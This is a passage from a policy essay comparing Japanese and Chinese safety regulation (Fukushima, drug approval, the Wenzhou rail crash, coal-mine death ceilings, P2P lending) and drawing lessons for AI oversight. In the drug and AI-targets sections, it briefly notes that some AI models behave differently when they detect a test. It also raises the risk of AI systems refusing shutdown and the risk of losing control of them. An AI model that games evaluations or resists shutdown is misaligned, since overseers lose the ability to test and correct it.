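NISA told the companies that they did not have to prepare for a long loss of all power because this was unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification for its decision. NISA ignored several requests for evidence of this exchange, so the commission had to use its legal powers to get it.

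These failures fit the idea of forbearance, but they happened after the catch-up period to which it supposedly belongs. By 2006 Japan was one of the richest countries in the world and had one of the largest nuclear industries, so the economic reason for leniency had gone. According to the commission, leniency persisted because regulators and companies had told the public for decades that reactors were safe, and both feared that a stricter rule would imply the old one had been inadequate and would help opponents in court.

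### What independence changed

Parliament created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in June 2012, and it opened that September. It is attached to the environment ministry, but the ministry cannot overrule its five commissioners, whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. In principle, the authority's staff may not return to ministries that promote nuclear power. Since July 2013 it has enforced binding standards for severe accidents, which earlier regulators had left to the companies. It can also apply new standards to old reactors, a practice called backfitting, and stop reactors that fall short.

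The authority has used these powers against important companies:

- In March 2020 a reactor at Sendai, in southern Japan, had to shut down because its owner had missed a deadline for building an emergency control facility against terrorist attacks.
- From April 2021 to December 2023 the authority barred TEPCO from operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity, because of poor security.
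- In November 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart. It could not rule out an active fault beneath the second reactor at Tsuruga.

METI wanted more reactors running, but the decisions stood. Evidence of this kind in NISA's record would weaken the placement expectation, but there is none. A defender of the theory could reply that Japan was no longer a developmental state by 2012, but then the theory would hardly apply to Japan's AI law either.

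The commission's chairman wrote in the preface that the disaster's fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience", while the commission's conclusions blamed organisations and rules. The organisations changed in 2012 and the culture presumably did not, so the authority's firmness supports the second explanation. But public opinion may also explain that firmness, because the disaster turned much of the public against nuclear power and made strictness popular.

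Restarts have been slow. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and the restart at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2026 brought the number back in service to 15, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). Nuclear plants generated 101 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026)), roughly a third of the level before the disaster. The authority is not solely responsible for this, since courts have halted reactors, companies have scrapped old ones, and by custom companies wait for the local governor's consent before a restart.

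Companies have caused some of the delays themselves. Paraskova (2026) reports in *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* that TEPCO postponed its second restart at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after finding a construction problem. According to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*, Chubu Electric withdrew its applications for two reactors at Hamaoka after a committee of outside lawyers reported the results of an investigation. The authority never had to refuse the Hamaoka applications, so a count of refusals understates the effect of its reviews.

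There are signs that the authority's independence is eroding. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on reactors' working lives from the authority's law to one that METI administers. METI now decides whether a reactor may run longer, although the authority must still find it safe. In August 2026 the authority extended the deadlines for building anti-terrorism facilities, which prevented at least one shutdown (Ziegler 2026, *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*). In 2020 it had let the Sendai reactor close for missing such a deadline. The extension may be sensible, since these facilities are hard to build on time, but it has probably also shown METI that the authority's deadlines can be changed.

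Fukushima fits the separation expectation, but that expectation was partly drawn from Fukushima. Other accidents fit it less well. In 1999 workers at a uranium plant in Tokaimura set off a nuclear chain reaction that killed two of them. Parliament responded with a law on nuclear emergencies, but the government then put NISA inside METI and gave it the leading role under that law. METI, which also promoted nuclear power, lost responsibility for safety only after the far larger accident at Fukushima.

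### Capture or national policy?

Much of what the commission found at NISA was ordinary regulatory capture, which can happen without a developmental state. The agency lacked expertise, relied on the companies' knowledge and gave way to their lobby, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. Regulators in many countries have grown too close to the companies they oversee. The United States also had a single body that both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974.

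The Japanese cases are distinctive because the pressure came from inside the government. At Minamata, MITI's officials thought they were doing their duty, and they pressed other parts of the government to do the same. Better rules on lobbying or gifts would not have stopped them. But according to Nagai, MITI often built its plans for the chemical industry from companies' own proposals. Companies had therefore already helped to decide what national growth required when the ministry defended Chisso on those grounds.

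At Fukushima the two causes are harder to separate. The commission describes TEPCO both as manipulating its regulators and as obeying METI, which took public responsibility for nuclear policy. TEPCO and METI could each leave safety to the other. METI's role mattered most in discouraging NISA, its own agency, from admitting that reactors were unsafe, since that would have counted against the ministry's policy. An agency outside METI, even one captured by industry, would have had one less reason to keep quiet.

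Making a regulator formally independent does not remove the pressure to protect industry, as the later history of Minamata shows. Japan created an Environment Agency separate from MITI in 1971, and that year the government made it easier for victims to qualify for compensation. Claims rose sharply, and the agency tightened the criteria in 1977. Kamata, a journalist who is fiercely critical of the agency, quotes one of its officials in 1991 warning that more successful applicants could bankrupt Chisso. Because the company had to survive to pay the victims, the agency responsible for helping them also had a reason to limit how many people qualified.

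## Drug regulation in China

China's first modern drug regulator was formally independent too, and it failed badly. The government created the agency in 1998, modelling it on the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in 2007 executed its first head for corruption. The agency has done much better since 2015. It has demanded sounder evidence from companies while approving new drugs faster, and Chinese companies now sell the rights to their discoveries abroad. No other case offers better evidence that promoting an industry and policing its safety can support each other.

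### The promoter takes over the regulator

Until 1998, the State Pharmaceutical Administration planned the drug industry's development, supervised the finances of state-owned drug makers and licensed medical devices, while a bureau of the health ministry approved drugs. The political scientist Dali Yang (2013) describes in *Regulatory Learning and Its Discontents in China* how the government merged their regulatory functions into a new State Drug Administration.

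China had formally separated drug regulation from industry promotion, but staff from the old industry body ran the regulator. Zheng Xiaoyu, who had led the industry body, got the top job because his agency outranked the health ministry's bureau. He had worked at a state-owned drug factory for more than 20 years, and friends in the industry had paid for the lobbying that won him his previous post. He put former secretaries in charge of drugs and medical devices, the two most important departments. Insiders later said that deputies from outside the old industry body were "almost idle".

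### Approval in bulk

Provinces had been approving drugs under their own standards, which were often low and always secret. In 1999 Zheng took over drug approval and set up an office of fewer than 20 staff to check the local licences against national standards. Companies and local governments lobbied hard, and in one three-month period the agency certified 147,900 local licences. If 20 people had done all the work, each would have had to check more than 100 licences every working day.

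In 2004 China's drug agency processed 10,009 new applications, or more than 38 per working day. By comparison, the US FDA's drug centre, with a staff of over 1,700, approved 78 new drugs and 321 generics in 2002. Many of China's "new" drugs were old ones in a different form, such as a tablet turned into an injection. Companies wanted their drugs classed as new because the planning agency, the NDRC, capped the prices of common drugs but gave makers more freedom to price new ones. They paid bribes to get this classification, and some officials sold one company's application file to another.

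Zheng also ordered every manufacturer to comply by July 2004 with good manufacturing practice, a set of standards for making drugs and documenting each step. The agency had certified about 1,000 companies between 1999 and 2002. As the deadline approached, it handed certification to the provinces, which approved nearly 5,000 companies in about a year.

In 2006 patients died after taking defective drugs from two Chinese manufacturers. Prosecutors charged Zheng with taking 6.5 million yuan in bribes, mostly for drug approvals, and the state executed him on 10 July 2007 for bribery and dereliction of duty. The agency then became far stricter, cancelling 157 manufacturing certificates in 18 months and issuing rules on recalls. When a contaminated leukaemia drug seriously harmed nearly 200 patients in 2007, the authorities recalled it and revoked the manufacturer's licence along with all 119 of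 its drug approvals. In 2008 the government put the agency under the health ministry.

Yang blames Zheng personally for much of this, noting that China's aviation and coal-mine regulators raised standards under the same political system. The leniency harmed patients without producing a strong industry. In Yang's account, easy approvals drew even property developers into copying drugs, and the competition drove down profits. A company had little reason to spend years on research when a rival could buy its paperwork.

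### The data check of 2015

By 2015 people were also angry about drugs they could not get. Only 79 of the 291 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2004 and 2014 won approval in China, according to *Can the accepting foreign clinical data policy improve innovation investment*. *Deconstructing and Historicizing Access to Medicines* (Li, 2021) describes the case that made the problem famous, that of Lu Yong, a leukaemia patient who had helped thousands of others buy an unlicensed Indian copy of the cancer drug Gleevec. Prosecutors charged him with selling fake drugs, then dropped the case after a public outcry.

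Industrial policy pushed in the same direction. The government's "Made in China 2025" plan listed pharmaceuticals among the industries that were to move from copying to invention. The State Council chose Bi Jingquan, a former deputy director of the NDRC, to run the drug agency. This supports the placement expectation, since the regulator's head came from a body responsible for growth.

On 22 July 2015, in Announcement No. 117, the agency ordered the companies behind 1,622 pending applications to check their own clinical trial data. They could withdraw their applications without penalty until 25 August. After that, if a company's data proved false, the agency would refuse all its applications for three years and blacklist those responsible.

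The prospect of an inspection led companies to withdraw far more drug applications than the order to check their own trial data did. CFDI's *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016), from the agency's inspection centre, puts the number withdrawn by late August 2015 at 317. Inspectors then began visiting hospitals, and the agency published its first rejections in November. By the end of June 2016, the total had reached 1,193, according to Fassbender (2016) in *CFDA*. That was 83 percent of 1,429 applications, a count that apparently excludes 193 requests to reduce or skip trials.

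The inspectors found some crudely faked test results. To win approval for a generic, a company has to show that it acts in the body like the original drug. Some companies had tested their own product against itself, which guaranteed a match. One laboratory reported 2010 results from a machine that did not leave the factory until 2011. The agency rejected 30 of the 117 applications it had checked by September 2016.

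News reports exaggerated when they claimed that 80 percent of China's trial data were fraudulent. The drug agency, then called the CFDA, replied that some companies had withdrawn applications because their records were incomplete or their trials had broken procedural rules. But it could not know how much fraud there had been. In a later round, it promised that it would name companies that withdrew before an inspection but would not investigate them (CFDA, 2017). This amnesty removed bad applications quickly, but the agency never learned how bad they were.

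Sound trials are also expensive. Chen, Chen and Chen (2021) compared trial costs at three hospitals. For a Chinese company testing a lung cancer drug, the cost per patient rose from about 26,000 yuan before the check to about 49,000 after it. Most of the increase paid for coordinators, who keep the records. Trial quality improved overall, but some coordinators did medical assessments that doctors should have done.

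### Faster review

The agency hired more reviewers and prioritized important drugs. The State Council also closed the old loophole by separating innovative drugs from modified versions and generics, as *Comparative Assessment of Pivotal Trials Supporting the Indication Approvals* explains. In June 2017 the agency joined the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose members agree on common technical standards for drug applications. China then began to accept foreign trial data.

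Su, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021*, measured the results:

| Median for new drugs, by year of approval | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time, all drugs | 22.1 months | 31.5 months | 15.4 months |
| Review time, domestic drugs | 32.5 months | 34.1 months | 16.7 months |
| Review time, imported drugs | 19.9 months | 10.0 months | 14.5 months |
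| Delay after first foreign approval, imported drugs | 5.1 years | 7.2 years | 5.0 years |

The backlog peaked at 22,000 applications in September 2015 and was gone by the end of 2017. The agency approved 9 new drugs in 2016, 41 in 2017 and 70 in 2021. It had added pointless steps in 2014, so comparing later review times with those just after that change overstates the reform's effect. Even so, review was 30 percent faster after the reform than in 2011–2013. Domestic drugs gained the most, as expected from a reform meant to help Chinese companies. Imported drugs still arrived about five years late, perhaps partly because the agency was now approving old drugs that had waited for years.

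There is less evidence on drug safety and quality than on the speed of approval. When inspectors checked whether factories could make a drug as its application described, 34 of 42 inspections ended in a pass in 2016, according to CFDI's *2016年度药品检查报告* (2017), and 42 of 45 did in 2017. CFDI's *2017年度药品检查报告* (2018) adds that unreliable data were no longer a prominent problem, though the agency was assessing its own reform. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* examined 141 uses for which China approved new cancer drugs between 2005 and 2020, and found that 73 had no documented survival benefit at the time of approval.

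### Strict review as industrial policy

Officials presented strict regulation as good for business from the start. BioWorld quotes one as saying that the crackdown on false data was "intended to encourage innovation". In 2016 the State Council ordered companies to retest older generics against the original drugs or lose their registration, and gave both safety and international competitiveness as reasons. The drug agency itself wrote a draft policy in 2017 to restructure the industry and make it more competitive, so it in effect had a joint mandate for regulation and industrial policy.

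The argument is that lax review under Zheng rewarded copying, so demanding real data made research more attractive by comparison. Common international standards then made the data more valuable, because a company could use a trial designed for Chinese approval to persuade a foreign regulator, or a foreign drug company considering buying the rights. Once Chinese companies wanted to sell original drugs abroad, a strict regulator at home became useful to them.

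Foreign licensing deals for Chinese drugs exceeded $100 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Value of China's innovative drug out-licensing deals hit new high in H1* (2026). By mid-September the total had passed $120 billion, 36 percent more than a year earlier, but Xinhua's *China's innovative drugs gain wider global reach, signaling growing recognition* (2026) puts the upfront payments at just over $10 billion. Most of the rest usually depends on how a drug does in trials and on the market. Physical exports were larger than the upfront payments, at 210 billion yuan (about $31 billion) in the first half of the year, but higher-value products such as finished medicines made up less than a fifth of them.

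The documents are better evidence of the motive for the reforms than of their effect. The government also increased research funding, and a state insurance agency created in 2018 offered a large market to any new drug it agreed to cover. Either could explain part of the boom. Still, foreign companies probably wouldn't pay billions for drugs backed by the kind of data that inspectors found in 2015.

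### The vaccine scandal

In July 2018 the authorities announced that Changsheng, a large vaccine maker, had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine. The government forced top officials to resign, including the leading figure in the drug reform, according to Pink Sheet's *Fast And Furious*. The reform had concentrated on new drugs and their trials, so it did little to expose false production records for an established vaccine.

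Two laws followed, and both took effect in December 2019. The Vaccine Administration Law requires manufacturers to record production data electronically and provides for tracing vaccines from factory to patient. The scandal had less influence on the revised Drug Administration Law. Su and colleagues trace many of its provisions to reform proposals that began in late 2016.

Factory inspections remained sparse. *Key person ethical decision-making and substandard drugs rejection intentions* reports that the national agency conducted 234 in 2018, for about 7,000 manufacturers. It says unannounced inspections began after the scandal, but CFDI had already reported 57 of them in 2017. Provincial inspectors also visit factories, so these figures understate the total.

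The timing expectation fits 2007 and 2019 well, since visible harm came before each tightening. It fails for 2015, which was probably the most important tightening of the three. No drug disaster prompted the data check, and the outcry over Lu Yong was about access to drugs. The agency also tightened its rules while the industry was still far behind. Zornoza (2013), in *China in High Risk Regulatory Phase, According to CFDA Commissioner*, reports that in 2013 the agency's previous head attributed the high rate of safety problems to rapid economic development. Stem-cell therapy does not fit the expectation either. *Policy learning in governing complex technologies* finds that Beijing swung repeatedly between developing the field and regulating it.

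Selectivity is a better explanation. Officials put most effort into original drugs, where bad data could drive away the industry's foreign customers. Patients taking cheap generics in rural clinics had long had less protection. Li writes that in the years before the reform, many provinces bought from the lowest bidder, and substandard quality and shortages became common. The order to retest generics did address that harm, but the state issued it late and partly because of export ambitions.

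### Why a chatbot is harder than a pill

Drugs suit strict regulation because officials can test them. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated purpose, and an inspector can compare a company's report with the hospital's records. Testing a sample can miss bad pills in the rest of the batch, so regulators also inspect factories. China's filing tests for chatbots also rely on a sample, in this case of the chatbot's answers, but no inspector checks how the company trained the model. The company can also change the model after approval, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

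Drug companies also have to satisfy foreign regulators, who have no duty to promote China's growth. According to Fassbender, European regulators coordinated only 12 inspections of Chinese trials between 2000 and 2016, so the pressure came more from their power to refuse a drug than from inspections. Aviation also benefited from foreign involvement. An interviewee in Asterisk's *China's Policy Failures* says that Boeing and Airbus were involved when China's air safety improved dramatically, and the interviewer contrasts this with food safety, which seems to be a constant struggle. AI companies face much weaker outside pressure. South Korea and Vietnam regulate chatbots but do not test each one before launch, and anyone can download an open-weight model without a regulator's approval. Foreign hospitals or governments could add some pressure by refusing to buy AI without independent test results.

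The last condition is that officials can identify the victims. A patient harmed by an injection has a doctor, a medical record and a batch number, so investigators can trace the harm to a factory. Officials can also identify someone hit by a driverless car or defamed by a chatbot, and trace the harm to its source. But a job applicant rejected by a biased model may never learn that bias was the reason, and a loss of control over an AI system might harm no one until it was too late to correct.

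AI that reads medical scans comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Hospitals can compare its results with later diagnoses, many foreign regulators must approve it as a medical device, and a missed tumour harms an identifiable patient. A general-purpose chatbot only partly meets the conditions. A powerful model that a company keeps for its own use meets almost none of them, because no foreign regulator has to approve it and outsiders cannot test it.

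## Railway and coal-mine safety in China

Train crashes and mining accidents are easier to notice than the harm from a badly tested drug, and China tried different remedies for the two. In 2013, less than two years after a high-speed train crash, it broke up the ministry that both built the railways and regulated their safety. It had already separated coal-mine inspectors from the industry's managers, and in 2004 it began holding back promotions for officials whose provinces had too many accidental deaths.

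### One ministry for everything

The Ministry of Railways planned China's lines, bought the equipment, ran the trains and regulated itself. Chen and Tang argue that it was an effective pilot agency, mainly because of its power as a buyer. They report that in 2005 the ministry merged 41 local railway bureaus into 18 and took over their right to buy trains, leaving manufacturers with no other customer in China. Foreign companies could sell high-speed trains only through joint ventures with Chinese partners, and the ministry refused to pay if a partner failed to master the technology. For one Siemens model, the Chinese side got the price down from 350 million to 250 million yuan per train and the technology fee down from 390 million to 80 million euros.

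The ministry then made three Chinese manufacturers compete on technical goals while more or less guaranteeing them a 15 percent profit margin. China had 285 high-speed trains in 2009 and 3,241 in 2020.

Some Chinese engineers saw the ministry's record differently. A Chinese-designed train had reached 321.5 kilometres per hour in 2002. But according to Dialogue Earth's *End of the high-speed myth?*, a former science official complained in 2006 that the ministry's leaders were blocking domestic designs just as they became commercially viable. The ministry did very well by Chen and Tang's measures of success, technology and exports, but neither measures safety directly.

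### The collision at Wenzhou

On the evening of 23 July 2011, during a thunderstorm near the eastern city of Wenzhou, a high-speed train ran into the back of another that had almost stopped on a viaduct. Forty people died and 172 were injured.

Railway signals are supposed to fail safely, which means that a broken signal should turn red. At Wenzhou one stayed green. Railway Gazette reconstructs the sequence from the official investigation:

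1. Lightning damaged the signalling. A fuse failed in a control unit called the LKD2-T1, which apparently stopped it from detecting trains on one stretch of track. A technician spotted three faulty signals but missed a fourth, which was showing a false green.
2. The dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains, let train D3115 go ahead with caution. The faulty equipment brought it to a halt on the stretch where the system could not detect it, and the driver could not reach the dispatcher by radio.
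3. The dispatcher's display showed the line as clear, so he sent train D301 along the same track.
4. After more than seven minutes the driver of D3115 got it moving again. It rolled onto the next stretch and reappeared on the display. The dispatchers tried to warn the driver of D301, but the trains collided less than a minute later.

The investigators blamed the people who had approved the control unit as well as the staff on duty. According to Han's (2012) summary of their findings, a research institute belonging to the state signalling company had developed the unit, the LKD2-T1, without a formal team, and had neither assessed it fully nor tested it. The parent company did not supervise the work. The ministry failed in its checks during bidding and inspection, and allowed the unit into service at Wenzhou without enough testing. The equipment had been in use since September 2009, according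 to Beijing Review (2011), so the fault went undiscovered for almost two years.

The ministry's conduct counts against the argument that a developmental state's leverage over companies makes it good at safety. As the only customer, the ministry had as much leverage as any regulator could want. It refused to pay when a Chinese company failed to learn a foreign technology, but it accepted a signalling system that nobody had properly tested. Like the South Korean governments that Amsden studied, it made its support conditional on performance, and the performance it cared about was catching up with foreign technology.

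In 2011 the Carnegie Endowment noted that the ministry had previously acknowledged the railways' vulnerability to lightning. It also cited a Chinese editorial complaining that there was no emergency plan for trains disabled by lightning.

### Fifty-four officials

The State Council published the findings on 28 December, more than a month after the legal deadline, and punished 54 officials. It held three men mainly responsible. According to Beijing Review's *Design Flaws, Mismanagement Blamed for Train Crash* (2011), two of them, including the former minister Liu Zhijun, had lost their jobs before the crash, and the third had died of a heart attack during the investigation. Still, the findings were unusually frank for an inquiry into a prestige project, naming the institute, the company and the ministry and describing the design flaws in detail.

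The government also slowed the trains and ordered safety checks across the network. Spending on railway construction fell from more than 700 billion yuan in 2010 to 469 billion in 2011. This looks like the abrupt tightening after visible harm that the timing expectation implies, but spending fell partly because the railway ministry, already deep in debt, found it harder to borrow. The government was restricting credit at the time, and the crash made investors less willing to lend to the ministry. Yang and Cao (2012), in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China’s High-Speed Railway Plan?*, correctly expected the long-term plan to survive.

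### The break-up

In March 2013 the government abolished the railway ministry. A new state company, China Railway Corporation, took over the trains and the ministry's position as the dominant buyer. A new regulator, the National Railway Administration, came under the Ministry of Transport and also inherited the task of implementing industrial policy. The last railway minister became head of the company, while the regulator ranked only as a vice-ministry. Chinese officials often ignore bodies of lower rank, so the regulator was poorly placed to discipline a national monopoly.

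After the Wenzhou crash, China separated railway safety regulation from railway operations, which resembles Japan's separation of nuclear safety from nuclear promotion after Fukushima. The crash probably helped to discredit the railway ministry, but the number of deaths alone can't explain the split. A collision on another line in 2008 had killed 72 people, far more than Wenzhou, and the ministry kept both jobs for five more years. By 2013, its debts and Liu's corruption had given the leadership two further reasons to abolish it.

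The new regulator's powers address the failure at Wenzhou. Under rules it issued in 2018, a company needs a licence to make signalling software or equipment, and must show that it has suitable production equipment, qualified engineers, and systems for quality and safety. The institute that built the LKD2-T1 without a formal team would probably have struggled to meet those conditions. Ministry of Transport rules in force since September 2023 keep the licence requirement and put safety first, though they also encourage companies to innovate.

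Suppliers changed their methods too. *Review of Practices of Safety Assurance in Chinese Railway* (2015) traces how the industry adopted European standards for proving that equipment is safe. *The important revelation of “7·23” passenger train accident* (Sun, 2012) includes stricter approval of new products among the lessons of the crash.

The safety record since then has been good. A high-speed train hit a landslide in Guizhou in June 2022 and derailed, killing the driver, and in November 2025 a test train killed 11 track workers in Kunming. But by the end of 2025, no later accident on the high-speed network had come close to Wenzhou's toll, although China's railways as a whole carried 3.855 billion passenger trips in 2023 alone, according to the Ministry of Transport's *2023年铁道统计公报*. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the break-up, because the railway ministry reduced speeds,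 recalled dangerous equipment and improved training in the months after the Wenzhou crash, while it was still both operator and regulator.

### Separating the inspectors from the coal industry

Several thousand people a year died in China's coal mines in the early 2000s. Most died out of sight of city residents, many of them in small private or village mines that local governments relied on for taxes and jobs.

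The central government abolished its coal ministry in 1998, along with most of its other industrial ministries, and set up a national inspectorate for coal-mine safety around 2000. At first the inspectorate was the office that managed the coal industry, working under a second name. In 2001 the government closed the industry office and kept the inspectorate, whose branches reported to the central government instead of the provinces. No single disaster seems to have prompted the change, so coal does not fit the separation expectation well. Deaths in the mines had been high for years, and the government was already reorganising its ministries.

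The authorities also closed thousands of small mines and merged others into larger groups. Pitts (2026), in a trade journal, credits these closures with reducing deaths to a few hundred a year. This is plausible, because a large mine can afford ventilation, gas sensors and trained engineers, and is easier to inspect than fifty small ones. The closures also suited planners, who wanted fewer, larger companies. Because they served both safety and industrial policy, the closures offer little evidence of which the authorities would put first if the two conflicted.

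China's coal mines had 0.045 deaths per million tonnes of coal in 2025, down 23.7 percent from the year before, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. China mines between four and five billion tonnes a year, so this rate implies roughly 200 deaths. Deaths per tonne can overstate improvements in miners' safety, though. If a machine doubles a crew's output without changing the danger to each miner, the rate still falls by half.

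### Ceilings on deaths

The inspectorate could punish mines but had no way to make provincial governors care about mine safety. In 2004 the central government gave every province a "death ceiling" for each of several kinds of accident. Officials in a province that exceeded a ceiling would find it harder to win promotion.

The economists Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the deaths that provinces reported with their assigned ceilings. Accidents depend partly on luck, and no governor can control the total to within one or two deaths. If provinces report honestly, totals just below the ceiling should therefore be about as common, across many provinces and years, as totals just above it. With a ceiling of 150 deaths, for example, a total of 149 should be about as common as 152.

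Fisman and Wang found that reported deaths in every category often came in just under the ceiling and seldom just over it. They call this pattern "suggestive of manipulation". An official close to the limit might leave out a death, record it under another heading or delay the paperwork until January. Some of the pattern could also reflect fewer actual deaths, if officials shut dangerous mines late in the year to stay under the limit, but that would be unlikely to produce such a sharp break at exactly the permitted number.

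The second finding is more encouraging. Some provinces made the careers of city officials depend on safety as well, and accidental deaths fell further in those provinces. City officials are closer to the mines than a governor is, and can send inspectors or close a pit. But they can also hide deaths more easily, so some of the extra improvement may have come from more concealment. The provinces that extended the incentive may also have been more serious about safety to begin with.

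A province's deaths in one year influenced its ceiling for the next, so a province that did very well could expect a lower ceiling. This could also have tempted officials to report more deaths than necessary in a good year, but Fisman and Wang found no evidence that they did.

The study shows that officials cheated near the limit, but not how many deaths went unreported overall. If a mine owner pays a family to keep quiet and the local government never hears of the death, hiding it doesn't affect the pattern of reported deaths near the limit. Even so, concealment is unlikely to account for most of the fall from several thousand deaths a year to about 200. The authorities would have to hide thousands of deaths every year, including those in large explosions, which are difficult to keep secret.

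### Deaths that nobody reported

Small accidents are much easier to hide. In October 2026, a court in Shanxi, a northern mining province, sentenced 41 people over 48 accidents at iron mines between 2006 and 2022, according to China Daily's *Shanxi court sentences 41 people over fatal mine accidents* (2026). The accidents killed 54 people, an average of just over one each, and members of contracted teams had failed to report some of them. The mines' two founders also paid officials more than 11 million yuan in bribes.

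The case also casts doubt on consolidation as a way to make mines safer. In 2011, during a national campaign to merge mines, the founders of two small operations transferred their rights to one company and worked under a single licence. They kept running their own areas separately and hiring unqualified contractors, so the miners faced the same risks as before.

Large coal-mine accidents still happen in China. On 22 May 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi killed 82 people and injured 128, with two still missing two weeks later, according to Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026). It was the country's worst mining explosion since 2009. At the 2025 death rate, mining about 1.8 billion tonnes of coal, more than a third of China's annual output, would result in 82 deaths.

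State television had first reported 90 deaths, according to Fortune (2026), and officials lowered the figure the next day. Revisions are common after a disaster, but officials can't be sure how many people died if a mine has no reliable list of who went down. Nova News reports that the State Council ordered a national crackdown on falsified safety data and on mines that did not know how many workers were underground.

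After the explosion, the authorities investigated the county's party chief and three county safety officials. The party chief had inspected Liushenyu a few months earlier, according to *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account* (Zhang, 2026). *Chinese safety official investigated over deadly Liushenyu Coal Mine blast* (Liang, 2026) reports that the authorities also investigated a deputy head of the provincial emergency department. In July, they opened a corruption case against the top mine-safety official in a major coal region, according to *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (Associated Press, 2026). These investigations do not prove guilt, but they raise the possibility that inspectors were still open to bribery a quarter of a century after China separated mine inspection from coal production.

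Companies' political connections point to the same weakness. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found that Chinese companies with a former senior official among their top executives had higher worker death rates and few if any safety inspections. When workers died, these companies' share prices fell and the connected executives tended to leave. Connections seem to have helped companies avoid the cost of precautions but not the consequences of an accident. An inspectorate outside the coal industry does not help much if its inspectors never visit the best-connected companies.

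### How well each remedy works

The two remedies address different problems. Separating the regulator from the promoter is meant for cases where the regulator knows about a danger but answers to someone who wants the product in service. It might have helped at Wenzhou, where an outside regulator could have kept the control unit out of service until the tests were finished. It does less against bribery, or against a local government that wants its mines open. Career targets leave that local government in charge but try to change its incentives, which is cheaper than building a new agency and can reach every county.

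The ceilings are also evidence against a simple version of the selectivity expectation, because the central government used them to hold every province accountable for accidental deaths, most of which happen one or two at a time. Prestige still mattered, however. Forty deaths on a high-speed train nearly halted railway construction, in a period when far more people died in coal mines every year and the mines kept producing.

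Tying an official's career to a safety target works only if someone, preferably not that official, can count the harm. The harm must also be frequent enough for the count to reflect the official's effort. A province with hundreds of deaths a year meets this condition because careful officials can expect fewer deaths than careless ones.

### Could either remedy work for AI?

Some AI harms could be counted in the same way. Driverless-car crashes can be counted and hospitals have records of misread scans, so a city that promotes driverless cars or scan-reading AI could be given a limit. A count of chatbot harms would depend heavily on reports from companies. If Hangzhou's officials had to stay below a ceiling on AI incidents, they would have a reason to discourage Lakeside, the invented start-up, from reporting that its chatbot had defamed someone. Without that report, the regulator would lack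 the information it needs to find the fault.

Accident-based targets work much less well for rare disasters. A developer with a 2 percent chance of causing a grave accident each year would be very careless, yet an official who supervised it for five years would have about a 90 percent chance (0.98^5) of moving on before one happened. In that case, the target would reward the official even for doing nothing. For loss of control of an AI system, the accident count would stay at zero until the one event the target was supposed to prevent.

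The government could set targets for precautions instead, such as the number of models that outsiders have tested for dangerous abilities. But officials can also meet such targets on paper, as the drug agency did in its rush to certify manufacturers.

Separating the regulator from the growth ministries is more promising for AI because it doesn't depend on counting harms. A separate regulator can refuse a release before the first accident, if it has the rank and legal power to enforce the refusal. It also needs a good test to require before release. Engineers could have found the fault at Wenzhou by blowing a fuse and checking the colour of the signal, but nobody yet has such a simple test for whether an AI system will accept being shut down.

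## Online lending and internet platforms in China

For years no Chinese agency was clearly in charge of online lending. Thousands of websites matched savers with borrowers, and by mid-November 2020 the authorities had closed them all. Earlier that month they had also halted the finance company Ant Group's share sale and begun a crackdown on internet companies, which they later relaxed. These industries resemble AI more than railways or coal mines do, because they involve digital services, private companies and some of the same regulators, including the CAC.

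### Lending without a bank

Peer-to-peer (P2P) lending websites connect savers with borrowers. A small factory that needs 100,000 yuan might borrow 2,000 yuan from each of 50 strangers, while the website checks the factory's credit and takes a fee. Demand was strong in China because state banks preferred to lend to large state-owned companies. In pure P2P lending, the savers bear the risk. A website that pools their money or promises to repay them itself is acting as a bank without a bank's reserves.

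Financial rules did not cover online lending websites, because the sites did not lend their own money. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) puts their number at 50 in 2011 and 2,595 in 2015, when they arranged almost $100 billion of loans, about three times the American total. The government encouraged them. In 2015 the State Council launched "Internet Plus", a plan to modernise older industries with digital technology, and ten government bodies issued guidelines for promoting internet finance.

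The guidelines outlined future regulation, but the detailed rules came too late for customers of Ezubao, one of the largest platforms. According to Fortune (2016), Ezubao offered returns of 9 to 14.6 percent a year, far more than banks did. It was a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. By January 2016 it had defrauded more than 900,000 people of almost 50 billion yuan, and there were protests in 34 cities.

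That August, regulators banned platforms from taking deposits, pooling money or guaranteeing returns. Almost half of the platforms had serious operating difficulties that year. Zhang links another wave of defaults in 2018 to the crackdown. Such defaults are a drawback of regulating late, because a platform that repays old investors with new money collapses once the new money stops.

In late 2019 the authorities gave the remaining platforms two years to become small-loan companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *P2P*. China Banking News reports that 29 were operating at the end of June 2020, 15 at the end of August, three at the start of November and none by the middle of that month, about a year before the deadline. Officials put the peak at about 5,000, according to Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020). That is far above Zhang's figure for 2015, possibly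 because it includes platforms that had already failed.

Caixin's *China's 3-Year Crackdown Leaves Just 3 P2P Lenders Standing* (2020) reports that the industry had 50 million investors at its peak, and that investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion) in August 2020. This was 16 times what Ezubao's customers had lost. By February 2021 police had recovered just over 80 billion yuan in assets, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021).

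### How the internet platforms grew

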